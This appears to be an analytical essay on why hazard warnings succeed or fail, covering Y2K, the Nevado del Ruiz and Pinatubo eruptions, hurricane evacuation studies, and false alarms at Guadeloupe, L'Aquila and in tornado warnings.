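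The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk* describes how senior US Air Force officers demanded zero risk, partly because they feared having to prove in court that they had been diligent. Staff checked refrigerators, sprinklers and a Toyota Land Cruiser. One participant said, "I wasted 10 months of my life."

Fears about embedded systems failing were also greatly exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, but analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. Some of the earlier alarm may have come from counting any wrong date as a failure. The International Y2K Cooperation Center points out that a machine that failed a Y2K test often kept running and only recorded incorrect information.

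Quiggin also argues that the sceptics' case was clear before the end of 1999. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen that year, which implied slightly less than twice as many in 2000. As no critical system had failed, he thought the best estimate for 2000 was zero. This argument is less convincing, because the start of a new financial year tests accounting software but not the clocks inside machines, which roll over only at midnight on 31 December. By 1999 many companies had also repaired their accounting software, so its good performance does not show how unrepaired software would have behaved.

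### What the practitioners reply

Thomas replies with a list of faults that engineers found in time. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. A Swedish nuclear reactor shut itself down in 1998 when its operators set the computers' clocks to 1 January 2000. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose steering control. BP's exploration business told its consultants that finding one error on its oil platforms had justified its entire Y2K programme.

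These examples show that some important systems were faulty, but not how common such faults were, because they leave out the systems in which engineers found nothing. The food company Kraft reported both kinds of result. It tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and about 4% of those, or three, had a problem. Testing 832 controllers to find three faults was worthwhile if any of those faults could have spoiled food unnoticed, but a company with less at stake might reasonably have waited.

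Thomas and others say Italy fared well because late starters benefited from earlier work. American and British customers had already pressed suppliers to correct their products, and early tests had shown which kinds of equipment were safe. The Conversation adds that software companies issued patches worldwide, which protected people who had made no preparations. Quiggin replies that patches could not have helped if engineers really needed to check vast numbers of individual devices, and asks why Australia did not also wait for others' repairs. His second point is strong for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to write the patches.

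Italy also did more than Quiggin suggests. By IDC's estimate, it spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999. Using telephone lines as a rough measure of how much technology a country used, Italy spent about $97 per line that year, and the United States spent about $195. The gap over the whole decade was wider because the United States had started earlier. Italy made its repairs late and for less money, so its experience supports Quiggin's view that other countries overspent, but not the idea that they could safely have spent nothing.

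Fix on failure works only if someone notices the failure. People notice a dead ticket machine at once, but the Sheffield screening software gave believable wrong results for 20 weeks. Waiting for failures is also riskier when many systems might fail on the same day, because their owners would all need the same few programmers.

Thomas and Quiggin both have a stake in the argument, because Thomas sold Y2K services and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would go wrong. But they partly agree. Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin agreed in *Y2K* that for large organisations whose critical systems relied on correct dates, the bug was "a big deal" and the repairs were a success. They disagree mainly about the other systems that people checked.

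### What evidence could settle it?

Comparing the total cost with the total benefit would not settle this disagreement. The United States spent $100 billion, about 1% of its output in 1999, so the spending paid for itself if it prevented the loss of about four days' output, which seems quite possible. But suppose, using invented figures, that the first $30 billion went to critical systems and prevented $400 billion of damage, while the other $70 billion prevented only $10 billion. The programme as a whole would have been an excellent investment, even though $60 billion of it was wasted. Thomas and Quiggin could therefore both be largely right.

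Better evidence would come from test records that covered every system, including those with no fault, and stated what each fault would have done and how long it would have taken to repair. Researchers could also have kept a random sample of unrepaired systems and run them past midnight on isolated machines.

Comparing similar companies that did and did not prepare would also help, but many of the unprepared companies received their suppliers' patches anyway. The fairest comparison would be between companies with custom-written software, because no supplier would have been repairing that software for other customers.

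Quiggin says no government seriously evaluated the repair effort. Australia's official account was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. The Senate committee judged that the American spending had been necessary, but it based this on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, when estimates for embedded chips were still far too high.

### How a quiet night became a "hoax"

*Rankin On Thursday* (Rankin, 2000) reported from New Zealand that, by 6 January 2000, some people were already claiming that computer consultants had invented the bug to make money. The claim was easy to believe because successful repairs left nothing to see and newspapers had spent years predicting disaster. Prevention often earns little public credit, and Young described his work as "all guts, no glory if we succeeded, and all blame had we failed".

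There was also some profiteering. Thomas recalls suppliers who refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy new models. Such profiteering does not show that the bug was invented. Even Quiggin thinks consultants amplified a concern that was already widespread, rather than causing it.

The official defence of the repair effort was not very convincing. According to *A precautionary tale* (2002), the most common response to questions about the cost was that the spending had been worthwhile "just to be on the safe side", a reason that could justify almost any expense. A published list of serious faults, with the evidence for each, would have been more persuasive.

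People then used Y2K to discredit other warnings. Quiggin recalls in *An echo of Y2K* (2009) that climate sceptics had mostly gone along with the Y2K consensus beforehand, but began citing it as a false alarm as soon as the date had passed. The Conversation reports that opponents of vaccination make the same argument.

### Why few hazards are like Y2K

The exact date of the Y2K hazard was known decades in advance, so managers could plan backwards from midnight on 31 December 1999, a deadline that other people's delays could not postpone. At Pinatubo, scientists could not give a date for the eruption, and an evacuation that began too early would have been hard to sustain.

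Engineers also understood the fault and could trigger it in tests, which nobody can do with a volcanic eruption. A company could set its computers' clocks forward, see some of the failures in advance, fix them and test again.

Finally, each owner could repair its own systems without waiting for a treaty or for its competitors to agree. Companies still relied on one another's deliveries, and those that exchanged data had to use compatible dates. But a bank that repaired its systems gained most of the benefit itself, even if other banks did nothing.

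A similar fault is due in January 2038. Many older systems based on Unix, a widely used family of operating systems, count time in seconds from the start of 1970, using a counter that can hold only about 68 years of seconds. Programmers are already changing some of these systems to use larger counters.

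## Do the four conditions explain why some warnings work?

All six successes had some of the four proposed conditions, but looking only at successes creates selection bias and cannot show that the conditions caused them. Suppose that 20 of 100 warnings led to timely action, and that 16 of those 20 had a clear owner. If 64 of the 80 failures also had a clear owner, then warnings succeeded 20% of the time both with an owner (16 of 80) and without one (4 of 20). Ownership would have made no difference, but nobody could learn that from the successes alone.

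A single case can show that a condition is not necessary for timely action, or that it is not sufficient, but never both.

| Condition present? | People acted in time? | Could the condition still be necessary? | Could it still be sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

Successes can only fall in the first and third rows, so they can show that a condition is unnecessary but not that it is insufficient. Failures are needed to show insufficiency, preferably ones that resemble a success in most other respects. The closest match for Pinatubo is Nevado del Ruiz, a Colombian volcano that erupted less than six years earlier.

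### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz stands about 120 km west of Bogotá and was covered by about 25 km² of snow and ice. The ice made even a small eruption dangerous, because hot ash could melt enough of it to send lahars down the valleys. Armero, a town of about 29,000 people, lay at the mouth of the Lagunillas valley, about 74 km from the summit. A mudflow had killed about 1,000 people in that valley in 1845, according to Scientific American's *November 13 1985 the Nevado del Ruiz lahars*.

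*Deadly Lahars from Nevado del Ruiz, Colombia* describes how the volcano became restless in November 1984, with earthquakes, more gas from the summit crater and small steam explosions. The National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991) reports that scientists installed seismographs in the late spring and summer of 1985. On 11 September, a larger steam explosion sent a mudflow down another valley, and many officials who had doubted the danger began to take it seriously. In early October, geologists produced one of Colombia's first volcanic hazard maps, which showed Armero in the path of lahars. Scientific American reports that the map was widely ignored.

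On the afternoon of 13 November the volcano emitted ash, which was falling on Armero by early evening. The provincial emergency committee discussed evacuation, but no effective order reached the residents. Local radio told them to stay calm. PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability* recounts that one resident, Gabrielina Ferruccio, went to church for advice, and the priest told her to "enjoy this beautiful show".

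The main eruption began at 9:08 p.m. It was relatively small and melted only about a tenth of the ice. The lahars travelled at about 30 km/h, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, and reached Armero about two and a half hours later. A storm had cut the power that night. The lahars killed about 23,000 people, most of them in the town, although many houses were a short walk from high ground.

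In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, Voight (1990) reconstructs the year before the disaster. He concludes that scientists had foreseen the hazard accurately but could not say when the volcano would erupt, and that the government was unwilling to accept the economic or political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. On his account, escalating signals were clearly present. Precedent was weak because the mudflow of 1845, though in the historical record, was beyond living memory and had not led to any rules. Ownership is harder to judge. The geological survey, civil defence, provincial governments and local committees shared the work, and none of them had practised ordering a town to evacuate at night.

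How much an evacuation disrupts people's lives depends on when it happens. If officials had emptied Armero after the explosion of 11 September, its people would have been away from their homes and jobs for nine weeks before the eruption. On the last evening they only needed to walk uphill for the night. But a walk at an hour's notice is only easy if someone has already decided who gives the order, how it will reach people and where they should go. Voight notes that officials were due to review Armero's emergency plan two days after the eruption.

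The Ruiz and Pinatubo cases are partly connected. The Ruiz disaster led Maurice Krafft to make his video and the USGS to set up its mobile volcano team. Filipino officials therefore benefited from a precedent on another continent that none of them had lived through.

### Scoring the cases

The table adds five other failures or late responses from earlier sections. A question mark means the score is doubtful. Tangshan had no usable warning, so it is not strictly a warning-response gap, but it shows what happened when the same national programme had no foreshocks to work with.

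| Case | Timely action? | Clear ownership | Precedent | Escalating signals | Cheap action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinatubo, 1991 | Yes | Yes: a settled procedure for warnings and orders | No?: none in local memory, but scientists knew of Ruiz | Yes: earthquakes, gas, a lava dome | Yes?: cheap for the state, costly for farmers |
| Haicheng, 1975 | Yes | Yes?: the province led, but some people left without orders | Yes: the Xingtai earthquake of 1966 | Yes: a day of foreshocks | Yes?: a night outdoors, but in freezing weather |
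| Bangladesh and Odisha, recent storms | Yes | Yes: national forecasters, with volunteers or state officials | Yes: the storms of 1970, 1991 and 1999 | Yes: forecasters track storms for days | Yes?: only for families near a shelter |
| Simeulue, 2004 | Yes | No: families decided for themselves | Yes: the tsunami of 1907 | No?: one earthquake was enough, though the sea also withdrew | Yes: a short climb |
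| Taiwan, 2019–2020 | Yes | Yes: a disease agency, then a command centre | Yes: SARS | No?: checks began on the day of the first report | Yes?: airport checks were cheap, closed borders were not |
| Y2K | Yes | Yes?: owners repaired their own systems, but directors took charge late | No: nothing like it had happened | No?: some early failures, but mainly a known date | Yes?: for critical systems, disputed for the rest |
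| Nevado del Ruiz, 1985 | No | No?: several bodies shared the duty | No?: the last deadly mudflow was 140 years earlier | Yes: a year of unrest | Yes?: only on the last evening |
| Bangladesh, 1991 | Too little | Yes: a warning programme 19 years old | Yes: the 1970 cyclone | Yes: a storm under observation | No: shelters were few and far away |
| Tangshan, 1976 | No | No?: no provincial government in the group could order precautions | Yes: Xingtai and Haicheng | No: no foreshocks | No?: weeks outdoors on a vague suspicion |
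| Nargis, Myanmar, 2008 | No | No: no practised routine | No: no comparable storm in memory | Yes: forecasters saw it days ahead | No: few places to go |
| Mentawai, 2010 | Too little | No?: little time for any official to reach the villages | No?: recent earthquakes had brought no large wave | No: weak shaking, at night | Yes?: a short climb, where there were hills |
| Canada, early 2020 | Late | Yes?: a national agency, but provinces share the powers | Yes: SARS | Yes: the virus spread from country to country | Yes?: early checks would have cost little |

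Warnings can work without a central owner, a precedent or escalating signals. Simeulue had no central owner, Y2K had no precedent, and Y2K's signals did not build up like a volcano's. Taiwan also made its first checks without waiting for signals to escalate. No success clearly lacked the fourth condition, cheap action, but this is weak evidence that it is necessary, since five of its six scores are doubtful. The score often depends on whose costs are counted.

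None of the four conditions is sufficient alone. Bangladesh had three of them in 1991, and at least 67,000 people still died. Canada may have had all four and was late, though it had only three if its provinces made ownership unclear.

Having more of the conditions might still improve the odds, but most of the evidence for this depends on doubtful scores. If every "yes" counts, including the doubtful ones, the successes average 3.0 conditions and the failures 2.0. Reversing every doubtful score changes the averages to 2.5 and 2.3. The people who made these judgement calls already knew how each case had ended. Knowing that Armero was destroyed makes it easy to call responsibility there "unclear". If the evacuation had worked, the same committees might have looked like healthy cooperation.

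Comparing different times within one case avoids some of these problems. The Y2K fault was the same in 1988 as in 1998, but most companies repaired it only in the later years, after auditors and regulators had made directors answerable. This supports ownership as an explanation. But by 1998 the deadline was also ten years closer and many programs had already begun to fail, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one condition.

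### What hurricane studies add

Hurricane researchers can survey thousands of households in the same storm and compare those who left with those who stayed, so they don't have to rely on a few famous cases. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of real hurricanes with 11 studies that asked people what they would do in an imagined one. People were consistently more likely to leave if they received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or a risk area, saw the storm or other people's reactions, or expected serious personal harm. Age, income and similar characteristics had weaker effects.

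*Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014) contains an earlier version of the analysis, which gives average correlations for the real hurricanes. A correlation of 0 means no association with leaving, and 1 means a perfect association.

| What the household received, saw or believed | Studies | Average correlation with leaving | 95% confidence interval |
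|---|---|---|---|
| An official warning or order | 16 | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.42 |
| Friends or neighbours leaving | 8 | 0.32 | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| Expected death or injury | 6 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Businesses closing | 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| Storm conditions | 2 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| The hurricane's intensity | 8 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Earlier experience of hurricanes | 17 | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.09 |

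Suppose that half of all households receive an order and half of all households leave. A correlation of 0.36 then means that 68% of those with an order leave, compared with 32% of those without one. For earlier experience, the same calculation gives 51% and 49%.

The result for official warnings supports a modest version of the ownership hypothesis, since someone must have the authority to give an order before people can follow it. The result for experience seems to count against precedent, but the kind of experience people have had probably matters more than whether they have had any. Many people who have been through a hurricane suffered little harm and may have learned that staying is fine. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing*, a survey of 362 residents in Bangladesh, found that people who had lost family members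 to cyclones were more likely to follow evacuation orders than those who had not.

The correlation for official warnings also overstates their effect, because officials order people out of the most dangerous places, where more would have left anyway. *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (2021) reports that when Hurricane Irma threatened Florida in September 2017, 58% of phone users under a mandatory order left home, compared with 36% under a voluntary order and 33% with no order. The 25-percentage-point gap between a mandatory order and no order includes both the effect of the order and the effect of living somewhere riskier. People's decisions also depended strongly on the elevation of their homes.

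Even with no order, a third of people left. Some estimates of lives saved at Pinatubo and Haicheng may therefore be too high, because they assume that hardly anyone would have left without official advice. The share who left was nearly the same under voluntary orders as with no order, which suggests that people respond more to a clear instruction than to official concern. Another possible explanation, which these figures cannot rule out, is that officials used voluntary orders where the danger was only slightly above normal.

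According to *HEvOD*, a paper that introduces a database of American evacuation orders, researchers still understand little about how much orders cause people to leave, mainly because most studies cover a single storm and rely on surveys and interviews afterwards. With many orders in one database, researchers could compare similar neighbourhoods that received different instructions, or that received the same instruction on different days.

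A newer review, *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), pooled 36 studies and linked leaving to mobile homes and perceived risk, much as Huang and colleagues had. It also linked leaving to being female and to being Hispanic, but the association with being Hispanic varied by region, and Huang's average correlation for it was zero. Findings about who leaves may not apply everywhere, even within one country.

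The four conditions may apply less well to volcanoes. Of the 83 articles in Thompson, Garfin and Silver's *Evacuation from Natural Disasters* (2017), 71 came from the United States and most dealt with hurricanes or cyclones, according to Evidence Aid's *Predictors for evacuation prior to disasters caused by natural hazards* (2024). In *Exploring the science of evacuation behavior and decision-making*, Kannangara, Kuligowski and colleagues mapped 667 articles and found gaps in research on the choice to stay or go in earthquakes, floods, tsunamis, eruptions and wildfires. They also call for more work with researchers in Asia and Africa. The best statistical evidence comes mainly from American hurricanes, while only one of the six successes involved a cyclone and none was an American hurricane.

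Comparisons between countries cover more hazards but are harder to interpret. The United Nations disaster-reduction office's (UNDRR) *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* reports that disaster mortality is nearly six times lower in countries with more comprehensive warning systems. These countries also tend to be richer and have stronger buildings.

### Trust, refuge, visible signs, time and luck

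Other explanations, such as trust in the people giving the warning, might fit the cases better than the four proposed conditions. In the survey of 362 residents, 94% expressed confidence in warnings in 2022, compared with 54% for 1991. The 1991 figure looks too high given the surveys taken soon after that year's storm, but trust has risen either way. Yet only 63% of the same respondents had evacuated before the most recent severe cyclone. About half of the rest stayed because they had sturdy homes. Near Pinatubo, residents often distrusted the scientists, but most households left anyway. Trust seems to help a good deal without being necessary or sufficient.

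A safe place to go seems more likely to be necessary, at least when people have to leave. Every successful evacuation had one, and the lack of one explains much of the death toll in Bangladesh in 1991. It is not sufficient either, because Armero had high ground nearby. Believing that a refuge is safe may matter as much as having one. *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* finds that people's intention to leave depends most on whether they think leaving would reduce the harm to them and whether they think they could be hurt at home. That study used an imagined hurricane, though, and people don't always predict their own behaviour well. In Huang's analysis, the correlation between storm intensity and leaving was 0.31 in imagined storms and only 0.07 in real ones. For official warnings, it was 0.15 in imagined storms and 0.36 in real ones. People seem to expect the storm's intensity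 to influence them more than it does, and to respond more to official warnings when a real storm comes.

Visible signs helped at Pinatubo, Haicheng and Simeulue, and the hurricane studies suggest that seeing neighbours pack is nearly as persuasive as an official order. But people also have to know what a sign means. Ash fell on Armero for hours before the lahars came, and a priest admired it instead of recognising the danger. On Simeulue, people knew what the signs meant from the smong story. These cases suggest that precedent helps, and that people without one of their own should at least be taught the lessons of someone else's.

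Armero also shows that lead time alone explains little. What matters is how much of it remains after people have decided and moved:

time to spare = lead time − time to decide − time to reach safety

In Langi, on Simeulue, the lead time was 8 minutes, and everyone escaped because the decision took almost none of it. Armero had about 150 minutes from the start of the main eruption, but the decision took nearly all of that time. Where safety is far away, travel takes more of the lead time than the decision does. The study of Irma concludes that officials should order evacuations at least two days before landfall, because orders on 9 and 10 September had little influence on when people left, while earlier orders preceded an increase in departures the next day. That is sensible advice for a state with crowded roads, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Departures peaked on 9 September,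 so an order on the 7th would have preceded an increase even if it had no effect.

Luck played a part in most of the cases. The Haicheng earthquake had foreshocks and struck in the evening, and smaller explosions at Pinatubo frightened people before the main eruption. At Armero, the lahars arrived at night, during a power cut, two days before the review of the plan. Luck is a bigger problem in a sample of famous successes than in a random sample. Suppose good warning systems work 80% of the time, poor ones work 20% of the time, and there are four times as many poor systems. Half of all successes would then come from poor systems (4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8), so someone who copied a successful system at random would have an even chance of copying a poor one.

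### When do officials listen?

The hurricane studies are about households, but the decisive failure at Armero came earlier, among officials who had to decide whether to order an evacuation. In *Warning about war*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto compared how officials in the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the EU and the OSCE (a European security organisation) dealt with warnings of armed conflict in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They challenge the common view that warnings fail because leaders are unreceptive or lack political will.

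Their concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), argues that earlier researchers counted too many documents as warnings. Most analyses of foreign crises either were not presented as warnings or buried the warning in caveats and routine reporting. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) had already argued for separating signs of danger from actual warnings. By that standard, much of what Armero received was not a warning. A hazard map shows where mudflows could go, but not whether people need to move tonight. Officials near Pinatubo had a map with a circle on it, and they also had a numbered alert level and advice to leave.

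Meyer and his co-authors identify six main influences on whether a warning persuades officials:

- how hard the particular crisis is to diagnose
- how much their government has at stake in the country
- the ability and credibility of the warners inside government
- how actively a small group of credible outsiders takes up the warning
- what else is competing for attention
- which policies officials already favour

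Only the first of these, escalating signals, resembles one of the four conditions, because it makes a crisis easier to diagnose. The influence of credible insiders and outsiders suggests that trust among officials matters more than the four conditions imply. This fits Pinatubo well, where the director of PHIVOLCS was willing to state a conclusion, and American scientists and a missionary reinforced the message from outside.

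The study also has a selection problem, since violence broke out in all four countries. It can compare warnings that persuaded officials with ones that did not, but it cannot show how often officials were right to ignore a credible person's warning about a crisis that then subsided.

Competition for attention may have mattered in Colombia too, even though officials there had a clear duty, a map and a year of tremors. A week before the eruption, guerrillas seized the Palace of Justice in Bogotá, and about 100 people died in the siege, including half of the Supreme Court's judges. Nobody knows whether the government would have pressed harder for an evacuation without that crisis.

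## How common are false alarms, and do they weaken the next response?

Before the Armero disaster, Colombian officials feared ordering an unnecessary evacuation. Their fear had some basis, since about half of restless volcanoes do not go on to erupt, and only about one earthquake in twenty is soon followed by a larger one nearby. But acting on alarms that are mostly false can still be worthwhile, and the evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings is mixed.

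### Restless volcanoes

*Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013) covers reports of unrest at 228 volcanoes between January 2000 and July 2011, mostly from the Smithsonian Institution's Global Volcanism Program. Unrest is a change from a volcano's normal behaviour that might precede an eruption, such as earthquakes, swelling ground or escaping gas. Of the reported unrest, 47% led to an eruption within the period. The share was about half at stratovolcanoes, which are steep cones, and 78% at shield volcanoes, which are broad and gently sloping.

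The 47% is only a rough guide. Of the 134 volcanoes where Phillipson and colleagues could establish how long the unrest lasted, 61 (46%) erupted. Of the 198 where they knew the time since the previous eruption, 135 (68%) erupted. Observers are also less likely to report unrest that fades away, so the true share that ends in eruption may be lower than in these records.

Waiting for more certainty leaves less time to act. Half of the stratovolcanoes that erupted did so within 35 days of the first reported unrest. At complex volcanoes, which have several vents or cones, the median time from unrest to eruption was two days.

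Volcanic unrest becomes a public alarm only when somebody raises the alert level. Volcanologists checked how alert levels changed around the time of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013.

| What officials did with the alert level | Share of 194 eruptions |
|---|---|
| Never raised it | 39% |
| Raised it only after the eruption began | 39% |
| Raised it, but lowered it again before the eruption | 3% |
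| Raised it beforehand, but not to a high level | 14% |
| Raised it in steps to a suitably high level | 5% |

The last two rows, which the researchers counted as adequate warning, add up to 19%. The figure was about 30% for larger eruptions. Many of the missed eruptions were small bursts of ash or steam that gave few detectable signs, so the low total makes the danger to people nearby look greater than it was.

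A third of the alerts concerned unrest that died down without an eruption, which implies about 59 such alerts. Another 38 gave adequate warning of an eruption, so roughly six in ten of these advance alerts were false alarms. The researchers considered the false alarms appropriate because the volcanoes were restless. They advised observatories to raise alert levels more freely, since late and missing alerts far outnumbered premature ones. This is good advice if a higher alert level mainly means closer monitoring and better preparation, but less clearly so where it automatically makes thousands of people evacuate.

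### Small earthquakes

After an earthquake, the chance of a larger one nearby within a week is about 5%, according to the USGS. *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California* (1985) puts the chance that an earthquake of at least magnitude 3 will be followed by a larger one within five days and 10 km at 6%.

Most of those larger earthquakes are harmless too, since a magnitude 3.4 after a magnitude 3.1 counts as larger. The chance of a main shock of at least magnitude 5, which could damage buildings, was below 1% after a magnitude 3 earthquake and about 6.5% after a magnitude 5.

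These figures are easy to confuse with the share of large earthquakes that have foreshocks, which is much higher. About half of California's biggest earthquakes had foreshocks, according to the American Geosciences Institute's *Geoscience FAQ*. PreventionWeb reports that the seismologist Daniel Trugman and a colleague found foreshocks, many of them very small, before nearly 72% of the main shocks they studied in southern California. Because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, neither figure is the chance that a tremor will be followed by a bigger one.

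Scientists sometimes use a fault's history to give higher odds. A USGS report explains that at Parkfield, California, they gave an earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more a 37% chance of being a foreshock, partly because about half of the magnitude 5 earthquakes there since 1934 had been foreshocks. A magnitude 4.7 earthquake in October 1992 triggered the highest alert, but the expected main shock did not come until 2004.

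Although it is unlikely, a large earthquake is occasionally followed by a catastrophic one. In March 2011, Japan had a magnitude 7.3 earthquake that seismologists at first called the main shock, and a magnitude 9.1 earthquake followed two days later, the USGS notes. Reasenberg (1999) warned in *Foreshock occurrence before large earthquakes* that California's foreshock rates might be much too low for very large earthquakes in Cascadia, off the Pacific Northwest coast.

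### When most alarms are false

Suppose 5% of a town's alarms are real, each real event would cause $100 million of avoidable damage, and acting on an alarm costs $1 million, or 1% of the damage it could prevent. If the town acts on 100 alarms, it spends $100 million and prevents $500 million of damage from the five real events. It saves a net $400 million, even though 95 of the alarms were false.

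The town could instead act only on the 50 most convincing alarms. If these included four of the five real events, it would spend $50 million and prevent $400 million of damage, for a net gain of $350 million. Ignoring the weaker alarms halves the cost but leaves the town unprepared for one disaster, so acting on every alarm is still better.

False alarms could reverse this result if they make people stop responding. The table is based on the assumption that costs and benefits both fall in proportion to the share of people who act.

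| Policy | Share who respond | Cost | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn on all 100 alarms | 100% | $100 million | $500 million | $400 million |
| Warn on the best 50 | 100% | $50 million | $400 million | $350 million |
| Warn on all 100 alarms | 60% | $60 million | $300 million | $240 million |
| Warn on the best 50 | 90% | $45 million | $360 million | $315 million |

If 90% of people respond to the selective warnings, warning on every alarm is better only if at least 79% still respond when every alarm triggers a warning (315 / 400). The right policy therefore depends on how much each false alarm reduces trust, as well as on how many false alarms there are.

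### Guadeloupe, 1976

The most famous needless evacuation for a volcano took place at La Soufrière, on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. The volcano became restless in July 1975. According to the timeline in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, a swarm of 296 earthquakes struck in November and December 1975, about 20 times the normal rate. Scientists warned the prefect, the French state's representative, that an eruption might follow. By early July 1976, instruments had recorded 3,189 earthquakes, 64 of them strong enough to feel.

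Steam explosions began on 8 July, and on 15 August the prefect ordered everyone out of the area around the volcano. More than 70,000 people stayed away for about four months. The explosions eventually stopped without any magma reaching the surface, and nobody was killed.

Scientists argued in public about whether fresh magma was rising. Haroun Tazieff, a well-known volcanologist, said it was not and that the steam explosions did not threaten the towns. Other scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant that magma was involved, and Claude Allègre, who directed the institute where Tazieff worked, supported the evacuation. Later examination showed that the glass was not fresh. At Pinatubo, gas measurements later helped settle the same question before the eruption, but the scientists on Guadeloupe had few instruments and little earlier data.

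Officials were more cautious because Mount Pelée, on the nearby island of Martinique, had killed about 28,000 people in 1902 in and around a town that nobody had evacuated. That disaster gave them good reason to take the unrest seriously, but they could not use it to predict what this volcano would do.

Phillipson and colleagues report a total cost of about $300 million in 1976, or more than $1 billion in 2013 dollars. The evacuation and the effort to revive the economy afterwards accounted for 90% of it. As they point out, a correct forecast would have avoided almost all of this cost, but nobody had a reliable way to make one.

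The retrospective analysis combined the evidence available in 1976 in a statistical model and put the chance of a magmatic eruption at about 40%. The uncertainty was so large that no outcome was clearly more likely than the others. If such an eruption would have killed 5% of the 70,000 evacuees, or 3,500 people, the evacuation would have saved 1,400 lives on average, at a cost of about $214,000 each. The 5% is a guess, but the calculation shows why evacuating could have been reasonable even though Tazieff was right about the outcome.

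Keeping everyone away for so long during the 1976 Guadeloupe evacuation is harder to justify. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) treats the episode as a problem of making decisions with uncertain evidence. An evacuation order with a review date and stated conditions for return would have let officials respond to new evidence without appearing to admit a mistake.

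### L'Aquila, 2009

Officials who want to avoid a false alarm can reassure people too much. Small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck on 30 March 2009. Meanwhile, a laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting earthquakes from radon gas measurements and had alarmed residents of the nearby town of Sulmona with a forecast that proved wrong.

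The national civil-protection department called a meeting of its expert risk commission in L'Aquila the next day, partly to calm the public. The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. He also agreed when the reporter suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine. His explanation was wrong, since a swarm of small earthquakes slightly raises the chance of a large one. At the meeting, the experts said that a major earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out.

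A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. There had been two noticeable tremors in the previous five hours. Relatives of some victims testified that their families used to leave the house after such tremors but stayed inside that night because of the official reassurance.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused them of assessing the risk carelessly and giving false reassurance, though many reports abroad described the convictions as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that decision in 2015.

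The chance of a damaging earthquake in L'Aquila was too low to justify emptying the city for weeks, but officials had less disruptive options. They could have said that such an earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, and that people in weak old buildings might want to sleep elsewhere after a strong tremor. Some families were already doing this without being told.

The convictions may have pushed officials towards issuing more warnings, since an official who could go to prison for reassuring people has a reason to warn them. In January 2013, three months after the convictions, thousands of people in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany spent a night outdoors after officials warned of possible further shocks, and no damaging earthquake came. One warning is not enough to establish a trend.

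### Do people stop listening?

Tornado warnings are the best test of whether false alarms weaken later responses, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. But researchers have reached different conclusions.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Simmons and Sutter tried to account for other differences between places and storms, but they could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

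Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed about 800 people and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to report taking protective action. But people's impressions of how often warnings were wrong had little relation to the actual rate in their county.

JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto did not find that false alarms weakened the next response in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The false-alarm rate in a respondent's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would act.

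Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Deaths depend on housing, the time of day and the storm's strength as well as on people's decisions, and the areas with the most false alarms may have had weaker houses that the statistics didn't account for. Surveys measure decisions more directly, but people may overstate how responsibly they behave.

Warnings also changed in 2007, when forecasters began to warn smaller areas around each storm. Before then they usually warned whole counties, so a family could hear many warnings about storms that never came near. Simmons and Sutter's data end before this change, and the later surveys followed it. Families may also count false alarms differently from forecasters, who count a warning as correct if a tornado strikes anywhere in the warned area. A family 10 km from the tornado's path may remember that warning as a false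 alarm.

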